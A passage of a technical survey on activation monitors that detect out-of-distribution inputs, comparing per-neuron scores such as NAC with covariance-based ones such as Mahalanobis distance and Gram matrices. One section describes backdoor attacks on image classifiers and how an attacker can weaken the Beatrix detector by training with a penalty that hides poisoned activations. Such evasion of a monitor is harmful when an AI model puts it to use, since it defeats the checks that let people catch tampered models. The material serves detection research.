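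The same happens with the two neurons of correlation 0.9. In a fully connected layer each channel has one position, so the pair entry is x₁x₂. For the point (1.5, −1.5) it is −2.25, while in 10,000 ID inputs it would rarely fall much below −0.6, so a range on this entry would catch the point. But the first row sum, x₁² + x₁x₂ = 2.25 − 2.25 = 0, is ordinary, and the second is also 0.

If violations like these explained much of the detector's success, using row sums instead of individual entries should have lowered its performance by more than half a point. OOD images seem either to disturb many pairs at once or to stand out mainly because of how strong their activations are. The diagonal results favour the second explanation, at least for these datasets. However, Sastry and Oore report the comparison with individual entries in a single sentence, without figures for each dataset, and almost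 any version of the detector does well on shrunken photographs.

### Detecting backdoored inputs

An attacker who can tamper with a network's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the network output the class the attacker wants when an input contains a certain trigger and behave normally otherwise. Older attacks use the same trigger for every image, such as a small coloured patch, while dynamic attacks use a different one for each image. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses Gram matrices to detect both kinds.

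Beatrix, the detector by Ma and colleagues, keeps the individual entries of the Gram matrix instead of row sums, and powers up to 4 are enough. It needs only about 30 clean images per class, which is far too few to fit a joint Gaussian, so it checks each entry separately. Ma and colleagues argue that this loses little because the products already include the correlations between channels.

Beatrix also replaces the recorded extremes with an interval around the median, extending ten times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) to either side. A single poisoned image among the supposedly clean ones can stretch a recorded range, but it barely moves a median. Beatrix still worked when 5 of the 30 images were poisoned, and it was much more robust to such contamination than Sastry and Oore's detector. DEEL's *Gram method*, the documentation of a software library, reports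 that a similar change, replacing the extremes with quantiles, improves results in ordinary OOD detection.

Ma and colleagues compared Beatrix with ABS, which assumes that a trigger works through a single compromised neuron, and with SCAn, which fits Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix. ABS tests whether a whole network is infected, while the other two test for infected classes. The table gives F1 scores.

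| Detector | GTSRB, same trigger | GTSRB, dynamic | CIFAR-10, same trigger | CIFAR-10, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 87.7% | 32.7% | 63.2% | 42.3% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

Ma and colleagues say ABS fails on dynamic triggers because these spread the abnormal activity over many neurons. That is a plausible argument against looking for one bad neuron, but a per-neuron monitor that adds up deviations could still detect changes in many neurons at once. ABS also tries to reconstruct one trigger that works on every image, which cannot work when no such trigger exists. SCAn does model covariance, but it fails almost as badly. It looks for a difference in mean activations, which dynamic attacks make much smaller.

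Ma and colleagues did not test Beatrix with only the diagonal entries of its Gram matrices, but they did test the scoring rule by replacing the median and its deviation with a mean and variance. This lowered the F1 score from 97.2% to 86.0% on single images from dynamic attacks on CIFAR-10. The way each entry was scored also made a large difference in Sastry and Oore's ablation.

An attacker who knows about Beatrix can weaken it. Ma and colleagues trained backdoored networks with an extra penalty that pushes the Gram matrices of poisoned images towards those of clean ones. With a moderate penalty on CIFAR-10, the network still classified 89.8% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. Beatrix then caught 83.3% of the poisoned images at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 51.7% at 1%. Doubling the penalty cut detection to 40.5% and 14.0%, but accuracy on clean images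 fell to 69.5%, which would probably make the owner suspicious.

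## Neuron activation coverage: a per-neuron score that beat multivariate ones

In Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix detector, the terms for single channels did almost as well as the terms for pairs. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector, NAC, that uses no pair terms. It scores each neuron against its own histogram and averages the scores. On the OpenOOD benchmark, NAC had better average results than 21 earlier detectors, including several that model how neurons vary together.

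The number that NAC looks up in each neuron's histogram depends on both the neuron's activation and the network's prediction, and therefore on the rest of the layer. This makes NAC's advantage over multivariate scores weaker evidence than it seems that a monitor can ignore correlation.

### From activation to coverage score

Neuron activation coverage comes from software testing, where coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Code that no test has run may contain undetected bugs. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to neurons, reasoning that a network is more likely to make mistakes when a neuron is in a state that training images rarely produced.

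To find the states, the monitor first lets the network classify the image, which gives a probability pᵢ for each of the C classes. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform prediction, which gives every class a probability of 1/C, and the actual one:

D = −(1/C)·(log p₁ + … + log p_C) − log C

D is zero if the network is completely undecided and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. Next, the monitor computes the gradient of D for each neuron, meaning how fast D would change if that neuron's activation z changed slightly. It multiplies the activation by this gradient and squashes the product into the range from 0 to 1:

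state = 1/(1 + e^(−α·z·∂D/∂z))

The parameter α controls how steep the squashing function is. A neuron has a state of 0.5 if its activation is zero or if it has no influence on D.

To build the histograms, the monitor computes these states for a sample of training images (1,000 in the ResNet experiments). It divides each neuron's range into bins and counts how many images fall into each bin. In a convolutional layer, each channel counts as one neuron. Each neuron has a single histogram covering all classes.

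To score a neuron's state on a new image, the monitor divides the number of training images in that state's bin by a fixed number and caps the result at 1. The fixed number was 50 for the last block of layers in the CIFAR-10 network, so a state in a bin with 20 training images scores 0.4, and one in a bin with 50 or more scores 1. The monitor averages the scores over the neurons in each layer, adds up the layer averages, and raises an alarm if the total is low.

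The cap makes NAC resemble the voting monitor of Hashemi and colleagues, because it limits each neuron's effect on the average to one vote, however common or strange the neuron's state is.

### How other neurons affect the state

Let gᵢ be the network's raw output for class i before the softmax, called a logit. The gradient of D with respect to gᵢ is pᵢ − 1/C, so the chain rule gives

z·∂D/∂z = sum over i of z·(∂gᵢ/∂z)·(pᵢ − 1/C)

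The factor z·(∂gᵢ/∂z) estimates how much the neuron contributes to the logit of class i. If the network assigns almost all probability to class k, the sum is close to the neuron's contribution to class k minus its average contribution to all classes, and if the network spreads probability almost evenly across the classes, the sum is close to zero. The same activation can therefore produce different states, depending on how the other neurons affect the prediction.

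To see what this adds, suppose a network has two classes, A and B, and two neurons in its last hidden layer. The logit of A is z₁ + z₂ and the logit of B is −(z₁ + z₂). Inputs of class A have activations around (2, 2) and inputs of class B around (−2, −2). Within each class, both neurons have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.9. The gradient for each neuron is tanh(z₁ + z₂), which is about 1 for class A and about −1 for class B. The product of activation and gradient is therefore around 2 for both neurons and both classes.

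An input with activations (2, −2) would pass a check on raw activations, because 2 and −2 are both common values for each neuron. But its two logits are equal, so the gradient is zero, and so is the product of activation and gradient for each neuron. A training input would need an activation about four standard deviations from its class mean to produce a zero, so NAC flags this input even though it scores each neuron separately.

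At (2.75, 1.25), the first activation is 1.5 standard deviations above its class A mean and the second is 1.5 below. This matches the point (1.5, −1.5) in the earlier two-neuron example, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is again 45. But the activations sum to 4, so the prediction and the gradient are the same as for a typical input. The products are 2.75 and 1.25, which are both ordinary, so NAC misses this input.

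In a last hidden layer like this one, the gradient reflects a broken correlation only if the break changes the prediction. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the Mahalanobis distance gets most of its signal from directions that hardly matter for classification. Neuron activation coverage and the Mahalanobis distance therefore detect different kinds of dependence, as the Gram and Mahalanobis detectors do.

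### Results on OpenOOD

The most competitive covariance-based detector in the comparison was ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Wang and colleagues published in 2022. *OpenMIBOOD* describes ViM as building on a simpler score called Residual, which measures the length of the part of an activation vector that lies along the low-variance principal components. ViM turns this length into a virtual logit and, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it, appends it to the real logits, as if the network had an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. If the real logits are 8, 2 and 1, a virtual logit of 4 gives the extra class a probability of 2%, and one of 9 gives it 73%.

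The CIFAR tests in OpenOOD use a ResNet-18 and four sets of OOD images: MNIST, SVHN, textures, and Places365 (photographs of scenes). The table shows averages over the four sets. KNN scores an input by its distance to the nearest training inputs in activation space, so it is multivariate but needs no covariance matrix.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
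|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC | 18.31% | 94.60% | 40.14% | 86.98% |
| KNN | 24.27% | 92.96% | 53.65% | 82.40% |
| ViM | 25.05% | 93.48% | 50.74% | 81.70% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 25.35% | 92.20% | 52.81% | 82.92% |
| Mahalanobis | 32.22% | 89.72% | 72.26% | 69.39% |
| Gram matrices | 72.34% | 71.73% | 64.44% | 73.36% |

NAC is ahead on every measure. On CIFAR-100, where its lead is largest, the separate OOD sets give a more mixed picture. These are AUROCs:

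| OOD images | NAC | ViM | Relative Mahalanobis | Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.15% | 81.89% | 79.74% | 80.71% |
| SVHN | 92.40% | 83.14% | 84.89% | 95.55% |
| Textures | 89.32% | 85.91% | 83.65% | 70.79% |
| Places365 | 73.05% | 75.85% | 83.40% | 46.38% |

On Places365, NAC does worse than ViM and about ten points worse than the relative Mahalanobis distance. Liu and colleagues suspect the network is the cause. It classifies only 77% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 95% for the CIFAR-10 network, so its neurons may behave less predictably. But the other detectors monitored the same network, and NAC detected the digits well.

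Another possible reason is that NAC relies on early layers, which mostly respond to an image's style, such as its colours and textures. MNIST digits differ greatly in style from CIFAR photographs, but Places365 scenes are also photographs. The tests with fewer layers, described below, support this explanation but don't prove it.

On ImageNet, the result depends on the network. The following AUROCs are averages over three OOD sets, calculated from the results for each set.

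| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| NAC | 95.29% | 93.16% |
| ASH | 95.74% | 51.55% |
| ViM | 92.68% | 92.84% |
| KNN | 90.18% | 90.81% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 86.39% | 92.60% |
| Mahalanobis | 74.25% | 92.60% |

ASH removes weak activations and rescales the rest before computing a score from the logits. It does slightly better than NAC on the ResNet but no better than guessing on the transformer, where NAC narrowly beats ViM. NAC's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance on the transformer comes entirely from the texture set. The Mahalanobis distance does better on the other two sets, with 96.01% against 93.72% on iNaturalist (plants and animals) and 92.38% against 91.58% on OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

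### Removing the gradient

If NAC succeeded because it scores neurons separately, histograms of raw activations should do about as well as histograms of states. Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by splitting the state into three parts: the activation, the gradient of the logits (how strongly the neuron influences each one), and how far the prediction is from uniform, which measures confidence. The figures for the full state match those for the last block of the ResNet-50, so their whole table of results appears to describe that block.

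| What the histograms record | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 45.70% | 89.42% |
| Logit gradient | 84.20% | 64.13% |
| Confidence | 59.39% | 80.96% |
| Activation and logit gradient | 43.43% | 88.90% |
| Activation and confidence | 44.71% | 89.47% |
| Logit gradient and confidence | 49.29% | 87.85% |
| All three | 26.89% | 94.57% |

Without the other two components, the AUROC falls by about five points and the detector wrongly accepts 46% of OOD images instead of 27%. The purely per-neuron version scores 89.42%, below ViM's 92.68% on the same network. So NAC beats ViM here only when each neuron's state includes information from the rest of the layer.

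The raw histograms still beat the Mahalanobis distance by 15 points. This gap is weak evidence about whether correlation helps, because OpenOOD's version of the distance doesn't normalise the activation vectors, and that alone can make it fail badly.

Adding only the logit gradient or only the confidence to the activation barely helps. The improvement comes from combining all three, which shows how much each neuron supports the predicted class. This could help because the state reflects dependence between neurons, or because it makes each neuron's score specific to the predicted class. The voting monitor achieves class specificity more simply, by keeping separate intervals for each class. Histograms of raw activations for each predicted class would help separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't include them.

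### Layers, bins and tuning

ViM and the basic Mahalanobis detector use only the last hidden layer, while NAC uses four blocks of layers. The next table shows how NAC's AUROC changes with the number of blocks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAC, last block | 93.21% | 58.37% | 94.57% |
| NAC, last two blocks | 94.35% | 85.25% | 95.05% |
| NAC, last three blocks | 94.46% | 86.94% | 95.23% |
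| NAC, all four blocks | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% |
| ViM, last hidden layer | 93.48% | 81.70% | 92.68% |

On CIFAR-100, NAC's whole advantage comes from the earlier blocks. With the last block alone it does little better than guessing, while even the Mahalanobis distance reaches 69.39%. On CIFAR-10, the single-block version is roughly level with ViM, with a slightly lower AUROC and a slightly better FPR95 (23.50% against 25.05%). It has a clear lead only on ImageNet, where removing the gradient lowered its score by five points.

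Using more layers doesn't always help a detector, though. OpenOOD also includes Lee and colleagues' detector, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 73.90%, well below the single-layer version's 89.72%. It detected MNIST almost perfectly but was barely better than guessing on Places365. NAC seems to combine layers much better, perhaps because the cap stops a few extreme values from dominating the total. A multi-layer version of ViM would be a fairer comparison, but the 21 detectors don't include one.

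It is harder to tell how much the histograms contribute, because Liu and colleagues didn't test simple intervals or bell curves in their place. A histogram can show that a neuron takes low and high values but never middle ones, which an interval can't. The closest evidence is a test on CIFAR-10 that varied the number of bins for the last block. The FPR95 was 25.19% with 10 bins and 23.50% with 50, so fine detail adds little. With 1,000 bins it rose to 40.36%, because most bins then contain too few training images to be reliable.

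The cap matters more. When Liu and colleagues raised it to 50 times the default density, so that very common states counted for much more than fairly common ones, the FPR95 rose from 23.50% to 36.70%. The steepness, α, matters most. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 raised the FPR95 to 92.69%, presumably because the squashing then pushes nearly every state to 0 or 1.

For each block, a developer has to choose the number of bins, the steepness and the count that fills a bin, which makes 12 settings in total. Liu and colleagues chose them using OOD validation images, as OpenOOD allows, with 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks. Other detectors in the benchmark also have settings to tune, but a developer without OOD examples could easily get much worse results from NAC than those in these tables.

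### Later evaluations

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reported that, as of February 2025, NAC was still the best method for already trained networks on OpenOOD's CIFAR leaderboard. The paper's results also show a weakness on near-OOD images with CIFAR-100 as the training data, where NAC's average AUROC was 75.94%, slightly above ViM's 74.98% but well below KNN's 80.18%. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues had found NAC and KNN nearly equal on near-OOD images, at 90.88% and 90.64%.

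Canevaro and colleagues then beat NAC on both CIFAR benchmarks with a detector that also examines features one at a time. It feeds the classifier's activations into a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, whose learned functions each take a single feature as input. Training changes a function only near the values that occur in the training data, so the detector treats a new input as OOD if its feature values fall where the functions have hardly changed.

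They point out that such a detector learns the distribution of each feature but not the joint distribution. In a two-dimensional test with training points arranged in an L shape, it wrongly accepted points outside the L. They therefore split the training data by class or with k-means, train a separate detector on each part, and take the highest score. With two parts, the detector followed the L much more closely. The clustered box monitors use the same remedy, so one of the detectors that overtook NAC deliberately restores some of the dependence between features.

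On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the best detectors adjust activations without using covariances. Yahiaoui and colleagues list an average AUROC of 96.53% on three OOD sets for SCALE, a method related to ASH. NAC scored 95.29% on the same sets.

Some large comparisons have left NAC out, so its current rank is uncertain. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained to classify ImageNet. The detectors included ViM, Gram matrices and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, but not NAC. No detector was best for every network. Training recipes that raise accuracy through heavy regularisation tended to hurt detectors that use the network's output or particular properties of its activations, and to hurt detectors based on geometry or statistics less. NAC depends on the confidence of the output,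 so it might also perform worse on such networks.

*OpenMIBOOD* also omits NAC from the 24 detectors it tests on medical images, so how NAC would do on them is an open question. Scores that use covariance did best. On near-OOD images, ViM had an average AUROC of 80.74%, Residual 79.82% and the Mahalanobis distance 78.61%. KNN followed with 71.58%, and softmax confidence reached only 53.19%. ASH and SCALE, which do very well on ImageNet, scored below 60%. The Mahalanobis layer ensemble scored 96.14%, but largely because it detected differences between scanners and imaging methods. It did much worse when images came from the same scanner and institution as the training data but showed a different type of cell.

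*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) independently tested NAC after adapting it to networks that predict numbers instead of classes. These networks have no class probabilities, so the paper replaced the divergence from a uniform prediction with the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the average output. It compared NAC on ten small datasets with two standard ways of estimating uncertainty, which measure how much predictions vary across several trained networks or when neurons are randomly switched off. NAC's score correlated most strongly with OOD status on six of the ten datasets.

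The OOD inputs in this test were artificial and lay about four standard deviations from the ID data in every feature. Detecting such a large shift hardly requires correlations. Franke and colleagues also tuned NAC on inputs of the same kind.

In their second test, which concerned errors on ID inputs, NAC's score had the weakest correlation with the size of the error on seven of the ten datasets. Franke and colleagues see this as a sign that NAC responds specifically to OOD inputs, but it is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to catch OMS inputs.

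### Covariance as a measure of test coverage

Software testers have had a similar dispute about correlation. They use coverage criteria to judge how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network, and many of these criteria count the neurons that the tests activate, or the parts of each neuron's range that they reach. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that this ignores how neurons vary together. If one class's cloud of activations rotated by 90 degrees, the network would behave quite differently, but they argue that the coverage scores might not change. Their alternative, NLC, computes the covariance matrix of each layer over the test inputs, averages the absolute values of its entries, and sums these averages across layers. They report that NLC tracks the diversity of a test set better than earlier criteria.

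In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that adding tests can lower NLC. Yuan and colleagues count only the increases, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The last layer supplied over 89% of the total. Kim and colleagues also dispute the original evaluation, which assumed that ordinary test images must cover more than slightly perturbed ones. In their experiment with 101 deliberately faulty networks, the perturbed images exposed 46 and the ordinary ones 44. They also object that adding up absolute covariances loses the structure of the covariance matrix. Three neurons with variances of 4 get the same NLC whether two of the pairs have a covariance of 1 or a single pair has a covariance of 2. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead,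 which is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If two neurons have variance 1 and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, NLC rises from 0.5 to 0.95, while the determinant falls from 1 to 0.19.

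## What each kind of monitor costs

The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 has 2,048 neurons. A per-neuron monitor stores two numbers for each neuron, either the ends of an interval or a mean and a variance, for a total of 4,096. A mean vector and a full covariance matrix take about 2.1 million numbers. A separate mean and covariance matrix for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 2.1 billion numbers.

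### Memory and arithmetic

The table assumes four bytes per number. It counts arithmetic in multiply-adds, the usual unit for a network's computation, and treats checking a limit as one operation.

| What the monitor stores | Numbers | Memory | Operations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval per neuron | 4,096 | 16 kB | 4,100 |
| One interval per neuron and class | 4.1 million | 16 MB | 4,100 |
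| Three boxes per class | 12.3 million | 49 MB | 12,000 |
| One mean vector, one covariance matrix | 2.1 million | 8.4 MB | 4.2 million |
| 1,000 class means, shared covariance matrix | 4.1 million | 17 MB | 6.2 million |
| 1,000 class means and covariance matrices | 2.1 billion | 8.4 GB | 4.2 billion |

A ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, which take roughly 100 MB, and needs about 4 billion multiply-adds per image. A single covariance matrix is small by comparison. Using it takes as much arithmetic as adding one more fully connected layer of 2,048 neurons, or about 0.1% of the network's total. A per-neuron monitor needs a thousand times less arithmetic than the covariance matrix, but on a network like this it can't save more than that 0.1%. It also uses less memory, unless it keeps separate intervals for each class, which take about as much space as the class means and a shared covariance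 matrix together.

The 6.2 million operations for the shared matrix assume an efficient order of calculation. A direct implementation subtracts each class mean and multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹, 1,000 times over, which takes as much arithmetic as the network itself. But if L is a matrix for which LLᵀ = Σ, then

(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) = ‖L⁻¹f − L⁻¹μ_c‖²

The monitor can store L⁻¹μ_c for every class, multiply the activation vector by L⁻¹ once, and then compute 1,000 ordinary Euclidean distances. Ferrari and colleagues use the same identity to compare image patches with stored training patches. The identity doesn't help when every class has its own covariance matrix. In that case, a monitor can save computation by checking just the predicted class, which takes 4.2 million operations, but it still has to keep all 8.4 GB available.

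A full covariance matrix is impractical in early convolutional layers. The first group of blocks in a ResNet-50 outputs 256 channels of 56 by 56 positions, or about 800,000 activations. Intervals for all of them take 6.4 MB, while a covariance matrix would take about 1.3 TB. Multivariate monitors avoid this by averaging each channel or by fitting a separate Gaussian at each position. Memory also matters on very small processors. A microcontroller may have room for 16 kB of intervals but not for an 8.4 MB covariance matrix.

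### Measured running times

Published timings vary much more than this arithmetic suggests. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) timed Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on an H100, a data-centre GPU, with two networks that classify CIFAR-100 images.

| Version of the detector | Network | Extra time, relative to the network's own |
|---|---|---|
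| Basic, without backpropagation | ViT-B/16 | 6% |
| Basic, with backpropagation | VGG16 | 120% |
| Several layers | VGG16 | 25 times |
| Several layers | ViT-B/16 | 47 times |

Lee and colleagues' input pre-processing requires the backpropagation, and it also runs the network a second time on the altered image. The original method repeats this for every monitored layer. Older measurements of the same detector probably include this step. *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reported that the detector takes four times as much computation as classifying an image. *XOOD* (2022) found that the Mahalanobis and Gram detectors each made inference more than ten times slower, while its own detector, based on extreme activation values, added about 30% to inference time. We can learn little from these figures about how much computation a covariance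 matrix takes.

Even without pre-processing, the overhead depends heavily on the implementation. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) measured an overhead of 18% for a Mahalanobis detector on ResNet-50 and 112% on ViT-B/16, but notes that more efficient implementations may exist. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised vectors was orders of magnitude slower than its own detector on ImageNet networks. Repeating the matrix multiplication for all 1,000 classes could cause such a slowdown, and the reordering above would then remove most of it.

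ViM, a covariance-based score, can take little compute. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) criticises ViM because its computation grows quadratically with the number of neurons, and proposes a detector whose computation grows linearly. But the version of ViM in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) projects the activations of a 2,048-neuron layer onto 1,000 directions, which takes only about 2 million multiply-adds. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), ViM took between 0.99 and 1.04 times as long as a simple score computed from the logits.

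Detectors that store the training activations themselves need more memory. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports a total of 8 GB for one such detector on a ResNet-101. If a detector stores only summary statistics, its memory use doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the box monitor in the toolkit by Azeem and colleagues ran out of memory, even on machines with 190 GB. The cause was probably the clustering or the way the toolkit handles recorded activations, since even 1,000 finished boxes on 2,048 neurons take only 16 MB. Their experiments took between 105 and 16,805 seconds on a CPU, but these times include tuning and evaluation, so they don't measure the time per input. No published study seems to compare the speed of per-neuron and covariance monitors on embedded hardware.

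### Why data is often the tighter limit

A per-neuron monitor estimates each neuron's variance separately. With 1,000 Gaussian samples, the standard error of each estimate is about 4.5% of the true variance, however many neurons the layer has.

Estimating a covariance matrix takes more samples as the layer grows. After their mean is subtracted, N samples vary in at most N − 1 directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is zero, so the matrix can't be inverted unless there are more samples than neurons. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so in a layer of 2,048 neurons, each class would have more than 700 directions with an estimated variance of zero. The covariance matrices for all 1,000 classes would take up 8.4 GB, and they would have to be modified before they could be used to compute a Mahalanobis distance.

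Having more samples than neurons makes the matrix invertible but not accurate. Let γ be the number of neurons divided by the number of samples, and suppose the true covariance matrix is the identity, so that the variance is 1 in every direction. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix spread out between

(1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)²

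With twice as many samples as neurons, this range runs from about 0.09 to 2.9. The Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates, so it gives some directions almost 12 times the weight they should have and others only a third.

This affects a monitor in two ways. First, new ID inputs get larger distances than the training inputs. The average squared distance is n, the number of neurons, for the training inputs and about n/(1 − γ) for new ID inputs, which is twice as large if γ is 0.5. A threshold set on the training inputs would then flag nearly every new input. Setting the threshold on held-out data fixes this, but the errors in the weights remain. Second, those errors make OOD inputs harder to detect. For a small shift of the mean, the gap between ID and OOD scores, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by about √(1 − γ), a loss of 29% with two samples per neuron and 5% with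 ten.

### Simulations and two real networks

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, studied this problem for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, as in a ResNet-101, with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 examples per class. They first simulated data with 2,000 independent dimensions. With 5,000 training samples, an OOD input had to be at a Mahalanobis distance of more than 62 to stand out from new ID inputs. With 20,000 samples, the threshold fell to 50. This fits the formula above, which puts typical new ID inputs at distances of 58 and 47 respectively, and training inputs at 45.

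They then shifted the OOD mean by 8 units and concluded that, with 5,000 training samples, the distance could not separate OOD inputs from new ID inputs. With 50,000 samples, their test statistic for the difference rose from 39 to 154, partly because they also increased the number of test inputs. The gap itself grew only from about 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 71% and 75%. Even the true covariance matrix would give only about 76%. The shift is hard to detect mainly because it adds 64 to a squared distance whose standard deviation among ID inputs is already 63.

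Estimation error did ruin detection in another simulation, which had two classes with 1,000 training samples each. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell to about 50%, while a method that compares the local density of points stayed above 80%. This case is extreme because 2,000 samples with two estimated means can't give an invertible covariance matrix in 2,000 dimensions. With 10,000 samples per class, the Mahalanobis distance came much closer to the local density method.

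These simulated features were all independent, so the covariance matrix had no correlation to capture. When Maciejewski and colleagues gave 1,000 of them a correlation of 0.5 in the ID data but not in the OOD data, the gap grew from about 1 standard deviation to about 13. An imperfect estimate from 20,000 samples was easily good enough to detect such a large change.

They also tested real classifiers, a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. These tests compare full covariance matrices with their diagonals on a classifier's own task, which the studies of factory defects could not do. The table shows AUROCs.

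| Network | OOD images | Euclidean | Variances only, per class | Full covariance, per class | Full covariance, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Noise | 98.81% | 94.57% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | SVHN | 93.00% | 86.59% | 89.33% | 91.13% |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 87.38% | 86.30% | 85.91% | 78.18% |
| DenseNet-169 | Noise | 98.99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DenseNet-169 | SVHN | 75.21% | 85.85% | 81.31% | 81.82% |
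| DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 73.29% | 69.77% | 69.42% | 65.65% |

The CIFAR-10 network had 2,048 neurons and 5,000 training images per class, and its full per-class matrices outperformed their diagonals by 2.7 points on house numbers. The CIFAR-100 network had 1,664 neurons but only 500 images per class, so its class matrices had no ordinary inverse, and the diagonals did better by 4.5 points. Estimation error would produce this pattern, but one network per dataset is weak evidence.

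The shared matrix did worst on both sets of OOD images that resemble the training data. It was estimated from 50,000 images, more than 20 per neuron, so lack of data doesn't explain its results. A single covariance matrix may have fitted these classes badly, as it did on some ImageNet networks.

A developer who needs only one matrix for all the data can use a fraction of a large training set. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) found in *TrustMix* that 1% of ImageNet, about 12,800 images, was enough. For 2,048 neurons, that is about six images per neuron, and the formula predicts a loss of separation of about 8%.

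### Compromises

Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix S with its own diagonal D:

Σ = (1 − α)·S + α·D

At α = 0 this is the full covariance matrix, and at α = 1 it is a diagonal matrix, which gives a per-neuron score. Any α above zero makes the matrix invertible if every neuron has some variance. Shrinkage doesn't change the memory or running time. Ferrari and colleagues use α = 0.07, but shrink towards a multiple of the identity matrix. If every neuron has variance 1, their α raises an eigenvalue of 0.09 to about 0.15 and nearly halves the excessive weight on that direction.

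The drawback is that shrinkage raises small variances whether they were underestimated or accurate. In the earlier example, a departure of ten standard deviations along a direction with variance 0.001 added 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. With α = 0.07 it adds only 1.4. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports this trade-off in a robot monitor. The Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD case but tended to overfit the calibration data. Shrinkage and principal component analysis made it more stable but "collapsed distinctions".

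A low-rank plus diagonal model assumes that neurons vary together because of a few shared factors. Its covariance matrix is D + UUᵀ, where U has one column per factor and the diagonal matrix D contains each neuron's remaining variance. With 50 factors, the model stores about 106,000 numbers for 2,048 neurons, including the means, and a standard identity for matrix inverses reduces the computation per input to a similar number of multiply-adds. For the two neurons with correlation 0.9, a single factor reproduces the covariance matrix exactly. But the model's variance in any direction is at least the smallest diagonal entry of D, so it may miss the nearly constant mixtures of many neurons that matter so much on some networks.

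A third option is to fit joint models to small groups of neurons. Dividing the layer into 128 groups of 16 takes about 19,500 numbers and 33,000 multiply-adds, and 1,000 samples are plenty for each 16-by-16 matrix. However, the groups contain only 0.7% of all pairs of neurons. Grouping the most strongly correlated neurons would make better use of the groups, but it requires estimating the correlations first. Monitoring a quarter of the neurons, which reduced detection only slightly in the CIFAR-10 study, would shrink the full matrix to a sixteenth of its size.

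The developer can also compute one rotation from all the training data and check each rotated coordinate separately. With a separate mean and variance for each of 1,000 classes, this requires storing about 8.3 million numbers instead of 2.1 billion. Each class needs only enough data to estimate variances, but the monitor misses correlations specific to each class, as the diagonal model in the Bayesian study does.

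### Alarms, updates and thresholds

A per-neuron monitor can list the neurons that caused an alarm. This helps with debugging if someone knows what those neurons respond to, or if the neurons all belong to the same part of the network. The Mahalanobis distance is harder to divide among neurons. For the two neurons with correlation 0.9, the point (1.5, −1.5) has a squared distance of 45, and each neuron contributes 22.5 even though neither value is unusual on its own. At (2, 1) the contributions are 11.6 and −4.2, and the meaning of a negative contribution isn't obvious. After a rotation, the monitor can identify the component responsible for an alarm, but that component is a mixture of neurons.

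Per-neuron intervals are easy to update. A box monitor widens an interval whenever new acceptable data fall outside it, but can't narrow it without the old data. A monitor based on means and variances stores a count, a mean and a sum of squared deviations for each neuron, and combines them with the same statistics for new data. If 1,000 old inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and 100 new ones have mean 1 and variance 1, the combined mean is about 0.09 and the combined variance about 1.08.

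Covariance matrices can be updated in the same way. If M is the sum of products of deviations over n old inputs, M_b is the same sum over n_b new ones, and δ is the difference between their mean vectors, Ferrari and colleagues compute the new total as

M + M_b + (n·n_b / (n + n_b))·δδᵀ

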